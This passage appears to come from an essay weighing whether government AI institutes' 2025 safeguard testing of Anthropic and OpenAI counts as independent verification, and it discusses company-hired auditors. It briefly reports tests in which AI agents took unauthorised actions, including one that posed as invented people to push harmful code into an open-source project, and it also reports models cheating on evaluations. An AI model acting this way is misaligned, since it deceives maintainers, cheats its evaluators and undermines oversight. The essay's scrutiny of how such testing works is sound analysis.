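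The best argument on this side is that the institutes could have contradicted a false account. They knew what had happened, and they have their own websites and reputations to protect. UK AISI does publish unwelcome findings. In July 2026, for example, it reported finding cheating by models in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A company that lied about the institute's work would risk public exposure and the loss of a useful partner.

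These arguments make it very likely that the tests took place, the institutes found serious flaws, and the companies changed their systems in response. But the arguments are reasons to trust the companies, and verification is supposed to reduce the need for that trust.

### The case against

The companies chose which findings to publish and how to word them. Readers of the posts cannot detect selective reporting, though an auditor at level 2 of the proposed scheme could. In the clearest known example, OpenAI's post omitted the August jailbreak that had beaten every layer of its safeguards. Under the accountants' standard, omissions can be misstatements, so a practitioner would have had to decide whether this one was material. It arguably was, because the post described the testing that had produced the jailbreak. OpenAI could reply that its post refers readers to the GPT-5 system card, which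 had already disclosed the jailbreak.

The institutes were also advisers. Anthropic says they challenged its assumptions about evidence, monitoring and rapid response, and identified areas where its threat models might need more support. This work is useful but closer to consulting than to assurance, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep the two strictly apart. An adviser who later judges the result is partly judging their own advice. The view OpenAI attributes to UK AISI has the same problem, because UK AISI's reports had helped improve the safeguards.

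The companies could also end the access that the testing depended on. Anthropic used this power in 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. In September, eWeek, citing the Financial Times, reported that the decision had caused concern in the British government and at the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies. Neither side disclosed whether British researchers would receive the model later.

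The timing could suggest retaliation. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had published a report on unauthorised actions by AI models during its tests of hacking ability. It recorded 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, the previous version. According to eWeek, one agent tried to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project and posed as several invented people to win approval for it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the provider's cyber safeguards, and it said the setup did not reflect commercial use.

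No public evidence shows that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of this report. After the incident, the company paused some external tests of hacking ability and tightened its containment and monitoring, which may explain the decision. The restriction of Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations may also have played a part, but it doesn't explain the decision by itself, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let UK AISI test it.

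Whatever the reason, the decision left UK AISI without a pre-release test of its own to check the improvement Anthropic reported. Anthropic said that severely harmful actions occurred in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditing standards in other fields allow. A financial auditor can do this in a report that investors expect to see. UK AISI had no comparable duty to report on Mythos 5.1, and the press learned of the refusal from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

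The Mythos case shows that the institutes depended in practice on the companies' goodwill. It came a year after the September posts, so it is not evidence that either institute softened its findings in 2025.

### Whether silence counts as confirmation

Neither institute is known to have objected to the posts. How much this silence is worth depends on how likely an institute would have been to object to a misleading statement. Suppose a reader is 70% confident that a statement is accurate before considering the silence. An accurate statement would draw no objection, and a misleading one would draw a public objection with probability r. (These numbers are invented too.) Then:

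P(accurate | silence) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − r))

If r is 80%, the silence raises the reader's confidence from 70% to 92%. If r is 10%, it rises only to 72%.

The value of r is probably highest for OpenAI's report of UK AISI's own view, lower for Anthropic's claim that its security had "materially improved", which is a matter of judgement, and lowest for an omission, since a complaint about one could reveal confidential information.

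The August jailbreak tests this last point. UK AISI had found the jailbreak, and its September note shows that its staff knew what was in OpenAI's post, but the note does not mention that the post left the jailbreak out. The staff may have seen no need to, because OpenAI had disclosed the jailbreak a month earlier. Still, anyone who took UK AISI's silence as a sign that the post was complete would have been wrong.

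The safeguard results in the AI Security Institute's December 2025 trends report are anonymous, so they neither confirm nor contradict either company's account.

An institute's silence about a company's blog post provides less assurance than a limited assurance report, in which a practitioner states that nothing came to light to suggest a material misstatement. The practitioner plans the work to reach a conclusion and explains the basis for it in writing. A practitioner who is not satisfied has to say so or withdraw, whereas an institute with doubts can do nothing, which looks the same to the public as agreement.

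### Independent testing with company reporting

A middle position is that the testing was independent but the reporting was not. The ISO standard supports this distinction because it defines testing, review, decision and attestation as separate steps that different organisations can carry out. In 2025 the institutes did most of the testing, while the companies decided what to tell the public and issued the statements. On this view, the posts are company declarations supported by government testing.

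This is the most accurate short description, but it is slightly too favourable to the testing, because the companies set some of the terms. Even if UK AISI had published every finding, readers would have had independent proof of the flaws but no tested claim about how strong the repaired safeguards were.

The answer may also depend on the reader. British officials may have received a full account, with the institute's own conclusions and any retest results. For them, the work could have been a sound second-party assessment. The companies' customers and the public had only the posts and the institutes' two short notes.

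OpenAI has reported another outside review more fully. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst a malicious user could do with it. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Neither September post contains such a record. A short statement from each institute would have been better still, and could have given the version retested, the date and the number of old attacks that still worked without revealing the methods.

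### Auditors hired by the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to bring in outside auditors. In September 2026 they joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX in signing an accord with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves".

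The companies agreed on dates in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that each will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

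These auditors could meet conditions that the September posts did not, because they would check a company against set requirements, namely the accord and the company's own standards. Under the ISO definition, the requirements must exist before an audit begins. The deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the standards are due, so the audit would have to wait until the standards are ready. A bigger limitation is that each company sets its own standards, so it could pass an audit against weak rules.

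The auditors may also look at different risks than the institutes did. The White House says the internal controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That requirement concerns models acting without permission, whereas the institutes' 2025 work dealt mainly with people misusing them. An audit limited to those controls would not show whether a universal jailbreak for biological requests still works.

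Each company will apparently choose its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that this has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. They recommend finding ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they examine. The published commitments do not specify who will pay, what the auditors may see, or whether they may publish their conclusions. If an auditor acts on a company's behalf and under its control, the ISO standard would still class the work as first-party.
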